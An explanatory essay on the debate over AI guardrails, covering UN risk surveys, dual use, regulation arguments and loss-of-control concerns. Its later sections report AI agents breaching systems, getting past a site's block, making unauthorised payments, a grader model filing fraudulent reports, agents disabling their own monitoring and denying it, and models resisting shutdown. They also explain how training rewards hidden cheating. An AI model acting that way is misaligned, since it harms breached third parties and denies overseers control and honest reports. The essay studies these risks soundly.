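# Using AI against global risks while limiting its own harms: the debate over guardrails

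## Global risks, guardrails and the terms of the debate

Governments, companies and aid agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast storms, watch for disease outbreaks and find flaws in software. The same technology helps attackers, makes mistakes and may come to act in ways its operators cannot stop. Limits meant to prevent harm from AI are called guardrails. The debate over them is about how much protection AI can provide and how much danger the world takes on in exchange. Nobody can measure either very well.

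Much of that debate uses the term "global risk". The United Nations' *UN Global Risk Report* defines a global risk as an event or condition with "a significant negative impact on a large portion of humanity and ecosystems". The definition in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* is similar but also counts damage to global GDP. Neither body says how large a "large portion" has to be, so which risks qualify is partly a matter of judgement.

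### AI in the UN's list of global risks

The UN's first report of this kind uses survey data from 2024. IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, gives its release date as July 2025. The United Nations (2024) drew over 100 candidate risks from more than 40 existing risk reports and narrowed them to 28. It then surveyed more than 1,100 people in 136 countries, including diplomats, company staff, academics and members of civil society groups. Respondents rated how likely and how severe each risk was, which together gave a score for importance. They also rated how well multilateral institutions, through which many governments act together, could identify, reduce and mitigate each risk.

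The UN uses the term "global vulnerabilities" for eleven risks judged both important and poorly prepared for. The environmental risks are shortages of natural resources, biodiversity decline, natural hazards and large-scale pollution. The societal risks are a new pandemic, other biological risks and the mass movement of people. The technological risks are cybersecurity breakdown, the concentration of power in technology companies, and the negative outcomes of AI and other frontier technologies. False and misleading information is in a separate category.

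AI ranked 17th of 28 risks for importance, well behind inaction on climate change, which ranked first. It made the list because of its preparedness scores. Respondents thought institutions were about as able to reduce and mitigate harm from AI (4.0 and 4.1) as harm from other risks (an average of 4.1 on both counts), but noticeably worse at identifying it (4.2, against an average of 4.7). They also expected the harm soon, with 42 per cent placing it between 2025 and 2031, a higher share than for any other risk in that period.

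The survey's entry for AI covers both intended and unintended effects, and gives inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation as examples. Respondents worried about biased hiring software therefore rated the same item as those worried about machines beyond human control, so the ranking doesn't show which AI harms need attention first.

The UN report also treats AI, one of the eleven vulnerabilities it covers, as a tool against several of the other ten. It closes with four imagined futures running to 2050. In the bleakest, countries and companies that can monitor the environment with satellites and AI protect their own people, then turn that lead into economic and military advantage while other countries go without. In a more hopeful one, cooperation during a pandemic improves data sharing, satellite imaging and AI, and lays the groundwork for governing the technology. These scenarios are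 exercises in foresight and are not evidence of what AI can do.

A second edition followed on 15 September 2026, with 1,300 respondents in 155 countries. The United Nations said concern about AI and frontier technologies "rose sharply", and AI-related risks entered the top ten in Europe and North America, according to allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026). Confidence in the institutions stayed low. Out of 28 risks, AI ranked 24th for preparedness and cybersecurity breakdown 26th, according to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026).

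Between 2024 and 2026, biological risks and new pandemics fell more in perceived importance than any other risk on the list. The drop probably reflects fading memories of Covid-19, since viruses did not become that much safer in that time. Some of the rise in worry about AI may likewise reflect news coverage. The UN presents its results as a snapshot of perceptions and warns that a risk that falls in the ranking may only have become less visible. Issues that draw less attention often lose funding, as allAfrica notes.

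### Where AI enters the handling of a risk

People can reduce a risk at four stages: by preventing the event, detecting it early, responding while it unfolds, and recovering afterwards.

Software security gives an example of prevention, because a defender who finds a vulnerability first can fix it before anyone exploits it. In September 2026 Microsoft, OpenAI, Alphabet, Anthropic and Amazon signed a joint letter warning that AI-driven attacks would become more widespread within months. According to the World Economic Forum's *Tech giants call for collective cyber defence action, and other cybersecurity news* (2026), one of the letter's proposals was to equip more defenders with AI capable of security work.

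AI is already cutting the time needed for genomic sequencing and pathogen tracking from weeks to hours, according to a commentary in the World Economic Forum's *At biosecurity's frontier, risks and resilience are on the rise* (2026). Faster detection may not lead health ministries to act sooner, and the commentary also warns that surveillance and response systems are struggling to keep up.

During the response to an earthquake, an image-recognition model can compare satellite pictures taken before and after it and mark the buildings that have probably collapsed, so that rescue crews know where to start. During recovery, the months of repair and compensation, an aid agency can use the same kind of map to decide which households to pay first.

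The stages depend on one another. An excellent flood forecast saves nobody if the alert never arrives or if the people who receive it have nowhere to go. Evidence that AI improves one stage does not by itself show that the public benefits, because that also depends on the other stages.

### Three kinds of AI system

The word "AI" covers systems with very little in common. A specialised forecasting model does only one task, such as learning from decades of weather records to predict tomorrow's wind, pressure and rain. A general-purpose model, such as those behind popular chatbots, can write, code, translate and help with research. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are known as frontier models. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps by itself, using software tools. Developers usually build one by letting a general-purpose model browse the web, run programs or send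 email.

Arguments about AI often apply claims about one kind of AI system to another. A weather model's success at predicting a hurricane's track is no reason to trust a chatbot's medical advice, because the two learned from different data and face different tests. Similarly, the worry that a frontier model could coach somebody through a cyberattack is no reason to delay a flood forecast. A chatbot's good safety record is also weak evidence that an agent built on the same model is safe, because a reader can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent may delete a file before anyone can stop it.

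These categories overlap, since an agent can use a specialised forecasting model as one of its tools. Specialised models are not always harmless either, and some in biology could help a person with bad intentions. It still helps to ask which kind of system a claim about AI concerns. Official language rarely makes this clear. By October 2026 the US government was calling the whole field "super intelligence" and asking other countries to adopt the phrase in a joint statement. Germany's finance minister, Lars Klingbeil, replied that he would continue to call it artificial intelligence.

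### Three kinds of guardrail

Developers build some guardrails into the model itself. They train it to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a pathogen more contagious, or they leave dangerous material out of its training data.

Other guardrails govern access and use. A company can check who its customers are, watch for suspicious patterns of requests and close accounts. It can also use staged access, which means releasing a powerful model first to vetted users, such as people who defend software, and later releasing the same model to everyone else.

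The remaining kind of guardrail is legal. A state can require tests before release, oblige companies to report incidents, or make them pay for damage. Members of the British House of Lords have gone further and urged the government to set up a "kill switch" for AI. Companies also make voluntary commitments on the same matters, but courts will not enforce these as they would a statute.

Each kind of guardrail can fail in a different way. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so the developer can't stop misuse by closing accounts, and a skilled user can retrain the model not to refuse requests. Access controls work only while the model stays on the company's own computers and nobody steals it. A law can cover every company in a country and still not apply to a foreign competitor.

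### Dual use, the offence-defence balance and the evidence dilemma

Guardrails are a complicated subject partly because dangerous abilities often can't be separated neatly from useful ones. A capability is dual use when it serves both protection and attack. The standard example is finding software flaws, because a defender who wants to repair a flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it need to make the same discovery. Forbidding a model to look for flaws denies its help to both.

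Whether a dual-use tool makes the world safer then depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether it helps attackers or defenders more, given what each must spend. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a hospital's software has 20 undiscovered flaws, and that an AI tool cuts the cost of finding each one from the $20,000 a human expert charges to $1,000. An attacker needs only one flaw, so the cost of an attack falls twentyfold. The hospital wants to find all 20, and the cost of its search also falls twentyfold, from $400,000 to $20,000. But the hospital must also test and install 20 repairs. If each repair costs $5,000, the hospital's total bill falls only about fourfold, from $500,000 to $120,000, so the tool helps the attacker more.

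Different assumptions give a different result. Once the repairs are in place, the attacker finds nothing, however easy the search has become, so a tool can favour attackers for a few months and defenders after that. If AI also writes and tests the repairs, the defender's remaining work shrinks too. The technology companies' letter on cyber defence relies on roughly this reasoning. Several signatories sell the models in question, which is a reason to check their reasoning but does not refute it. The balance may well be worse for defenders in biology, because vaccinating a population takes longer than updating a server.

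Governments also face an evidence dilemma, because they can act early on weak evidence or wait for strong evidence while harm may grow. Acting early may ban something useful or guard against the wrong danger, while waiting may mean that the first strong evidence is a disaster. The choice is harder for AI than for most technologies because models change within months, so a careful study of one model may appear when a much stronger successor is already on sale. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by an international group of experts, sorts the risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic effects. Evidence accumulates at different speeds for these risks, which makes the choice harder for some than for others.

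The dilemma applies to benefits as well. If a government holds back a flood-warning system until its benefits are fully proven, people may also die in the meantime.

### How officials state both halves

In the autumn of 2026, the heads of two large international institutions each argued for both AI and guardrails in the same remarks. UN Secretary-General António Guterres devoted nearly half of his opening remarks at a press conference on 16 September to AI, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). He said it had "enormous potential" for education, health systems and resilience to climate change, but he also named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports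 his warning that voluntary pauses in development will not solve the problem if they are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied".

Six days later he told the General Assembly that the leading AI countries should share what they learn about new dangers and work together to test models and develop safeguards (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*, Reuters).

Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said in Bangkok on 16 October that AI was already strengthening the world economy, but that "if there are no safeguards, then the risks may exceed the opportunities". She compared the technology to Formula One cars racing with no barriers to protect the audience. AsiaOne's *IMF chief says AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards* (2026) reports that she still supported self-regulation by the industry, with input from the main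 AI countries, because she thought governments were badly placed to oversee something that changes so fast. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, sat on the same panel and wanted more compulsion than she did. He said testing should not be completely voluntary and favoured regulation by the countries that produce AI.

Georgieva and Guterres differ in what they fear and whom they would put in charge, though they sound alike. Georgieva worried, among other things, about an economic shock if AI fails to raise productivity as quickly as investors hope. Guterres was concerned about systems that outpace human understanding, and he wants governments to act together. Not all governments accept that new guardrails are necessary. President Trump has argued that existing safeguards are sufficient. Slodkowski (2026) observed in *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down*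 that this put him at odds with Guterres.

Most positions in the debate come close to one of three views. The first is that AI can prevent so much harm that countries should adopt it quickly under light rules. Erin Browne of the US Treasury leaned toward this view when she complained in Bangkok that the IMF dwelt on risks and gave too little weight to opportunities such as AI. The second is that AI's own risks come first, so developers should show they can control their most powerful systems before they build or release stronger ones, even if this delays some benefits. The third is that safeguards and innovation support each other, because people adopt tools they have reason to trust and a society that can absorb shocks can take the risk of experimenting.

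## The case for using AI quickly under light rules

People who want AI adopted quickly point to the deaths that hazards already cause. The science writer Highfield reports in *Artificial Intelligence Democratises Flood Forecasting* that floods alone put nearly 1.5 billion people at substantial risk and do around $50 billion of damage a year. Storms and epidemics cause further harm. AI makes it cheaper and faster to watch for these hazards and respond to them, so in their view, each year a government holds the technology back leads to more deaths.

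Supporters of light rules also argue that lawmakers who act before anyone understands AI's harms will probably guard against the wrong ones. They say such rules will favour large companies, which can afford to comply, and will give the lead in AI to countries that regulate less.

Forecast records and field trials can show whether AI is useful, but not whether a licensing law would come too early or drive start-ups out of the market. That depends on how regulation works in practice. Someone could believe that AI flood warnings save thousands of lives and still want the government to test frontier models before release.

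The best-known statement of the moral claim is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in October 2023. He wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths, and that letting people die for lack of it was "a form of murder". His list of enemies included existential risk, tech ethics and the precautionary principle, the idea of holding a technology back until somebody shows it to be safe. More recent advocates mostly cite costs, competition and China.

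### The cost of a year's delay

The World Bank has estimated that raising warning systems in developing countries to the standard of developed ones would save an average of 23,000 lives a year, according to Highfield. The estimate comes from a 2012 working paper by Stéphane Hallegatte, an economist at the bank, and covers weather hazards in general, so floods account for only part of it. It also assumes a complete upgrade, including instruments and working alerts as well as better forecasts.

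If a rule postponed that whole upgrade by one year, the expected loss would be 23,000 lives, and a three-year delay would raise it to 69,000. A gradual roll-out would not change the total much, because a late start delays every later stage as well.

But AI is only one part of a warning system, and a rule on AI may not touch it. A fairer sum is:

lives lost = *L* × *s* × *d* × *r*

Here *L* is the number of lives a complete upgrade would save each year, *s* is the share of those lives whose saving depends on AI, *d* is the delay in years, and *r* is the share of AI warning projects that the rule delays. Suppose, for illustration, that AI accounts for a tenth of the lives saved. A three-year delay to every project would then result in 6,900 more deaths. If the rule delays only one project in ten, the number is 690. If it covers frontier models but not specialised forecasting models, the number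 is zero.

Google's flood forecasts offer a little evidence about *r*. The company began with a pilot around Patna in India, was providing forecasts for public alerts by 2018, and by 2023 covered 80 countries and some 460 million people. The obstacles Highfield describes are missing river gauges and a shortage of data. Regulation doesn't come up. That is one project by a very rich company, so it can't rule out that smaller ones get stuck, but anyone who blames rules for flood deaths needs to name a rule that delayed a warning. (Whether better forecasts actually save people is another matter, and one for field trials.)

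The sum also leaves out deaths from disasters that a skipped safety test would have prevented. Andreessen's moral reasoning applies to those deaths just as well.

### Rules that come too early

President Trump told reporters on 13 September 2026 that people who wanted guardrails were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026). David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI until March and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, similarly said he thought "this is becoming a panic" in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

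The more careful version of this worry is one side of the evidence dilemma. Legislators regulating a new technology mostly work from imagined cases. If they guess wrong, companies spend money preventing an unlikely problem, and the rule tends to survive because officials and compliance staff have organised their work around it.

This seems right about detailed bans, but it is much less persuasive against a duty to test models or report incidents, because governments learn what the harms are from tests and reports. Rules can also leave room for correction. Trump's own executive order of June 2026, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets no fixed threshold for the models it covers. It leaves that decision to the National Security Agency, which uses a classified test of hacking ability that agencies must maintain. The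 claim that something "won't happen" is also a forecast, so the people who make it should give evidence too.

### Sacks on regulatory capture

Sacks accused Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve its own interests. In November 2026 Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, outside evaluators working inside the labs, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build the next one. He also wanted the government to be able to block a model's training or release.

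Sacks replied that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He thought the plan could not work for the many small custom models that businesses are now building. Suppose audits cost every company $5 million a year. A lab with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.01 per cent of it on audits, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend half.

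A law can avoid most of this by exempting models below a set level of capability, and Amodei did aim his proposals at frontier labs. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially open-weight ones. Legislators have to choose between burdening small firms and exempting those models.

Sacks distrusts the labs' motives too. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind backed a coordinated slowdown in September, he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down by themselves and should stop asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He has a point, since companies that agree to slow down together also agree not to compete on speed, which keeps the leading company ahead.

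Some people who share this suspicion want more regulation because of it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one, but also thought an unregulated race would produce the worst outcomes. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wanted rules that Anthropic and OpenAI had not designed. Distrust of the labs is a good reason to keep them from writing the law, but a poor reason to let them police themselves.

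Sacks does accept one legal guardrail, product liability, which makes a company pay for the damage its product causes. He prefers this to having officials approve models in advance. The European Union's version covers standalone software from 9 December 2026 and is strict, so a victim need not prove that the maker was careless. Liability suits the light-rules view because no official has to predict the harm, but it works badly for the largest risks. No company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and a court may struggle to trace an attack to an open-weight model that someone else has altered.

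### LeCun on exaggerated dangers

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio are now deeply worried about AI, but LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about it wiping out humanity.

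He was just as calm about recent incidents in which AI agents went astray, including one in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said the agents did what OpenAI had asked of them. He blamed the sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments meant to contain them, which he described as "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents "totally preventable".

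He had already argued on technical grounds that large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are "dumber than a cat" and that making them bigger will not produce human-level intelligence, according to *Safety vs Innovation?* (Daou, 2026). His research aims to build safety into a system's design. In Seoul in October, he added that AI improves gradually and field by field, so no superhuman machine can suddenly appear and take over (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, in Korean).

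Michael I. Jordan, another senior researcher and a pioneer of machine learning, holds a similar view to LeCun's. In an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he called "superintelligence" a science-fiction term and said such talk does real harm once it dominates public debate.

If they are right, the case for slowing AI to prevent a takeover loses most of its force. Other dangers remain, because an agent that can't rule humanity could still break into a hospital's computers. LeCun himself said in Seoul that today's AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development, and the exception for software matters a great deal for hacking.

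His explanation of the incidents is also hard to reconcile with light rules. He thinks many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, which doesn't support leaving containment to them. In Seoul he said that developing AI is safer than building jets if proper safety standards are in place. Governments enforce the standards for jets, and a regulator must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers.

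LeCun's deeper fear is about who controls the technology. In November he accused Amodei of exaggerating dangers so that governments would outlaw open models and leave power with a few companies. Anthropic says it never sought a ban (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*). Both men run companies with a stake in the outcome. LeCun's new firm, AMI Labs, is working on an alternative to large language models.

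### The race with China and American policy

The Trump administration is the most powerful supporter of this view. Its main argument is that if American labs slow down and Chinese labs do not, dangerous systems will be built anyway and someone else will control them. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and the government's website for *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* describes a race for "global dominance" in which the country with the largest AI industry sets the world's standards and gains the economic and security benefits.

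This argument has shaped policy. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls the "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" of differing state laws. In May 2026 he called off signing another order, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, Newsday reported. The draft had asked developers to show the government their most capable models 90 days early. The version he signed in June cut that to 30 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in that part authorises compulsory licensing.

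The administration has since moved a little. In late September Trump was still calling for AI to stay "exactly where it is" (Gold, 2026, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*). Days later he and the heads of leading companies signed an accord to "self-police", with internal and external reviews. In December six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes the cabinet as "fiercely divided" on AI.

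Rivalry and saving lives are different reasons for speed, and they can conflict. A flood forecast protects a family in Bangladesh no matter who built the model. Yet in June 2026 the US government blocked foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, which LeCun compared to banning the printing press (Kitson, 2026, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*). LeCun wants the technology spread widely, while the administration wants America ahead and will restrict access when that helps. The rivalry argument also depends on the assumption that the other side will not restrain itself. Bengio disputes this. According to Digital Watch's *Davos roundtable calls for responsible AI growth*, he said that even rivals gain from preventing AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons.

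### Technical safeguards before laws

Takayuki Morita, chief executive of the Japanese technology company NEC, makes a milder version of the case. In *'The digital harness'*, an opinion article on the World Economic Forum's website, he says he wants to "harness" innovation without slowing it. (The Forum notes that the views are his alone.) He fears that if every country writes its own detailed rules, development will concentrate in a few regions and the rest will benefit less.

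He would rather build protection into the systems, an approach he calls "regulatory minimalism by design". His examples include software that flags doubtful answers as the model produces them, watermarks that identify AI-made content, and models that run on local computers so that sensitive data never leaves the organisation.

Morita acknowledges that skilled users can get around watermarks and that aggressive filtering can slow a model's responses. He calls proportionate oversight "vital" and says technical safeguards need independent verification and incentives for compliance. Companies have little reason to pay for verification or compliance unless customers, insurers or governments insist, so his proposal probably needs more law than its slogan suggests.

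### Which uses a rule delays

The argument that delay causes harm counts against rules in general only if a rule slows protective uses of AI about as much as dangerous ones. This is often untrue for specialised models, since a rule on frontier models need not apply to flood-forecasting models.

The assumption is more realistic for general-purpose models, because their skill at finding software flaws can serve both attack and defense. Even then, a rule's effect depends on its design. Trump's June order allows staged access, in which developers and the government can jointly choose "trusted partners" who get a powerful model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. If those partners include hospitals and nobody leaks the model, defenders get a head start on attackers.

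A rule can also delay legitimate users more than criminals. A health ministry will obey the law, but criminals don't apply for permits, and many can use an open-weight model or one from abroad. If a broad licensing rule made the ministry wait a year for a tool that spots outbreaks, the delay would hurt patients without slowing anyone who misused a downloaded model.

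## The case that AI's own risks come first

People who hold this view accept that AI can save lives, but they object that companies build and release stronger systems before working out how to control them. This is tolerable as long as mistakes are small and reversible, but supporters doubt that mistakes will stay that way, so they want proof of control first.

Much of the evidence for this case comes from two scientific assessments. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the *International AI Safety Report 2026* in February, with guidance from more than 100 experts. In July, a panel of 40 scientists set up by the UN General Assembly published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026). Yoshua Bengio chaired the February report and co-chairs the UN panel, whose report cites the February one several times. Their agreement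 is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

### Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories. One is malicious use, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm. AI can make harmful work cheaper or reduce the skill it takes. In the case of propaganda, researchers cited by the UN panel made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive through extra training, and small open models could be as persuasive as frontier ones, so a propagandist doesn't need a large budget. Malicious use also includes getting help from AI with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons.

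Malfunctions do harm that nobody intended. A language model learns to produce plausible text, but many changes to a sentence keep it fluent while making it false. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Malfunctions also include loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

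Systemic risks come from widespread use, even if each use looks harmless. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, a standard chatbot raised scores in maths practice by 48 per cent, but students who had relied on it did worse in a later assessment. A version that gave hints raised practice scores by 127 per cent and reduced the later damage. One student who gets worse at algebra has a private problem, but a country where most students do has a public one. (The European Union uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale harm from general-purpose models.)

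A guardrail against one of these risks may do nothing about another. Checking customers' identities makes misuse harder, but it will not correct a bad translation.

### The UN panel on safeguards and capabilities

The UN panel concluded that the pace of AI development is "already exceeding risk mitigation and governance capacity". When it announced the report, the United Nations (2026) said that current safeguards "cannot keep pace" with AI's growing capabilities.

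The panel has good figures for capabilities. According to one study it cites, the length of the software tasks leading agents can complete has doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, it grows three- to eightfold in a year.

No comparable measure exists for safeguards. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and found that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness. Companies largely design their own safety tests, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a good result may not predict their later behaviour.

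This is strong evidence that knowledge about safeguards lags behind, but weaker evidence that the safeguards themselves are falling behind. Some safeguards have improved. Bengio and colleagues found that users now have a harder time tricking models into giving harmful answers, although rephrasing a request or splitting it into steps still sometimes works.

Bengio told Kawamori, in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable. Science can guarantee very little about any technology, but drugs and aircraft must at least undergo rigorous outside assessment. The panel points out that AI has no standard equivalent.

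### How training could lead to a loss of control

Developers train a model by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from people's ratings of the model's answers. In other cases they come from an automated grader, which might check whether a program passes its tests. Developers want honest answers and working programs, but training rewards whatever scores well, which can include flattery that pleases a rater or a trick that gets a program through its tests.

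A simple model shows when cheating pays. Suppose a grader gives one point for a task that looks finished and none otherwise. An honest attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and the grader catches a cheat with probability *c*. Cheating earns more on average when

1 − *c* > *q*

On a hard task, honest attempts might succeed 10 per cent of the time. If a grader gives one point for each answer it accepts and catches 80 per cent of cheats, cheating would earn an average of 0.2 points and honest work 0.1, so training would favour cheating. Taking away a point for each cheat caught would lower cheating's average to −0.6. But the model can also raise its score by cheating in ways the grader misses, so the penalty can train it to hide its cheating as well as to work honestly.

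Greater capability affects both sides of this inequality. A stronger model is better at honest work, which raises *q*, and better at hiding cheating, which lowers *c*. The problem gets worse if models improve faster at hiding cheating than at honest work, or if developers keep setting tasks at the limit of what their models can do.

The consequences also grow when an AI that games its grader is an agent. A chatbot may flatter people, but an agent can use email, money and other people's computers. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub. The agent then hid the evidence, set up a fake user to vouch for the code and hacked the email of the person who maintained the software.

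Misbehaviour may also become harder to see. Developers can often read a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI found this reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour in its Astra model. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has warned that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

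A capable agent might also seek power whatever its task, because money, computing capacity and freedom from being switched off are useful for almost any goal. The UN panel reports that AI systems in laboratory settings have broken safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. This is the least certain part of the argument, because a model can cheat on one task without having any goal that lasts beyond it. In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, though they drew on evidence from before December 2025.

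### Christiano and Hinton in November 2026

Christiano helped invent RLHF and once led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. In November he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would be in charge, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reported that he called the odds "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

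He has also put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he said there was a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. He evidently thinks such a system could exist without seizing power. But he told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

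These numbers are one expert's judgement, and there are no past takeovers to check them against. But Christiano knows the training methods from the inside, and he criticises his own organisation. According to Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, he wrote when he joined the board that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

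Geoffrey Hinton, who hosted the lectures, said that superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. He compared human supervision of such a system to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". Unlike the child, people can design the system and test many copies of it beforehand, though this advantage shrinks if the copies can tell when they are being tested.

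### What OpenAI's agents did

After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI set up a public page for cases in which its models acted without authorisation. By 16 October it had listed 19 cases. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, most dated from May or June, and the company took months to notice or disclose them.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The breach caused a political row. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). An agent can evidently enter a government system without permission, and the victim may not hear about it for months. Loss of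 control would also require the agent to keep going after people tried to stop it.

One case on OpenAI's page is directly relevant to the argument about training. A model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked its request. The model repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical, but went ahead. The automated grader marked some of its responses incorrect and others correct, so the misconduct did not reliably lower its score. That doesn't prove that earlier rewards caused the behaviour, though Bengio has suggested they did in the Hugging Face case, because when a scoring program misses a cheat "it pays out anyway".

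In another test, a model made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. In its reasoning, it described the funds as "effectively abandoned". The model could identify a limit and still produce an excuse for crossing it, so teaching models the rules may not be enough. However, the payment served its assigned task and is not evidence that the model had a goal of acquiring money for itself.

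Some incidents involved the systems used to supervise AI. On 6 October a model that OpenAI uses as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. OpenAI disclosed this within ten days, which suggests that its monitoring had improved since the summer. Agents also weakened the company's safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and one of them later denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Weakening monitoring is closer to loss of control than stealing a dataset is, because people need monitoring to know when to step in. But it doesn't show that the agents were trying to escape supervision, since an agent may remove a monitor simply because it interferes with a task.

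Outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received some 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The case is a good reason to treat the 19 as a minimum, although posts on a dormant wiki are hardly a catastrophe. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out in total, nobody outside the company can calculate how often they misbehave or whether newer models are better.

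OpenAI says it has since tightened security, improved its grading and cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation. If that ends the incidents, Yann LeCun, who blamed bad containment, will have been largely right. But customers want agents that can use the internet, so this kind of containment can't protect the public after release.

### Protections that AI cannot speed up

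Some people hope that AI will solve the problem by speeding up safety research along with everything else. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that many protections are not technical. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI at least as good as the best humans at every mental task. Even if researchers could make such systems do exactly what their owners want, countries would still have to keep them from malicious owners and stop rivals from going to war over them. People would also have to prevent companies and ministries from gradually handing power to machines out of a feeling that they must keep up.

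These jobs require laws, treaties and institutional changes, which the authors say "cannot be sped up arbitrarily". They concede that language models can improve political deliberation. But suppose a law takes six months to draft and another 18 for consultation, negotiation and voting. If AI makes the drafting ten times faster, the law still takes almost 19 months. In that time companies may release several new generations of models. A race also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder.

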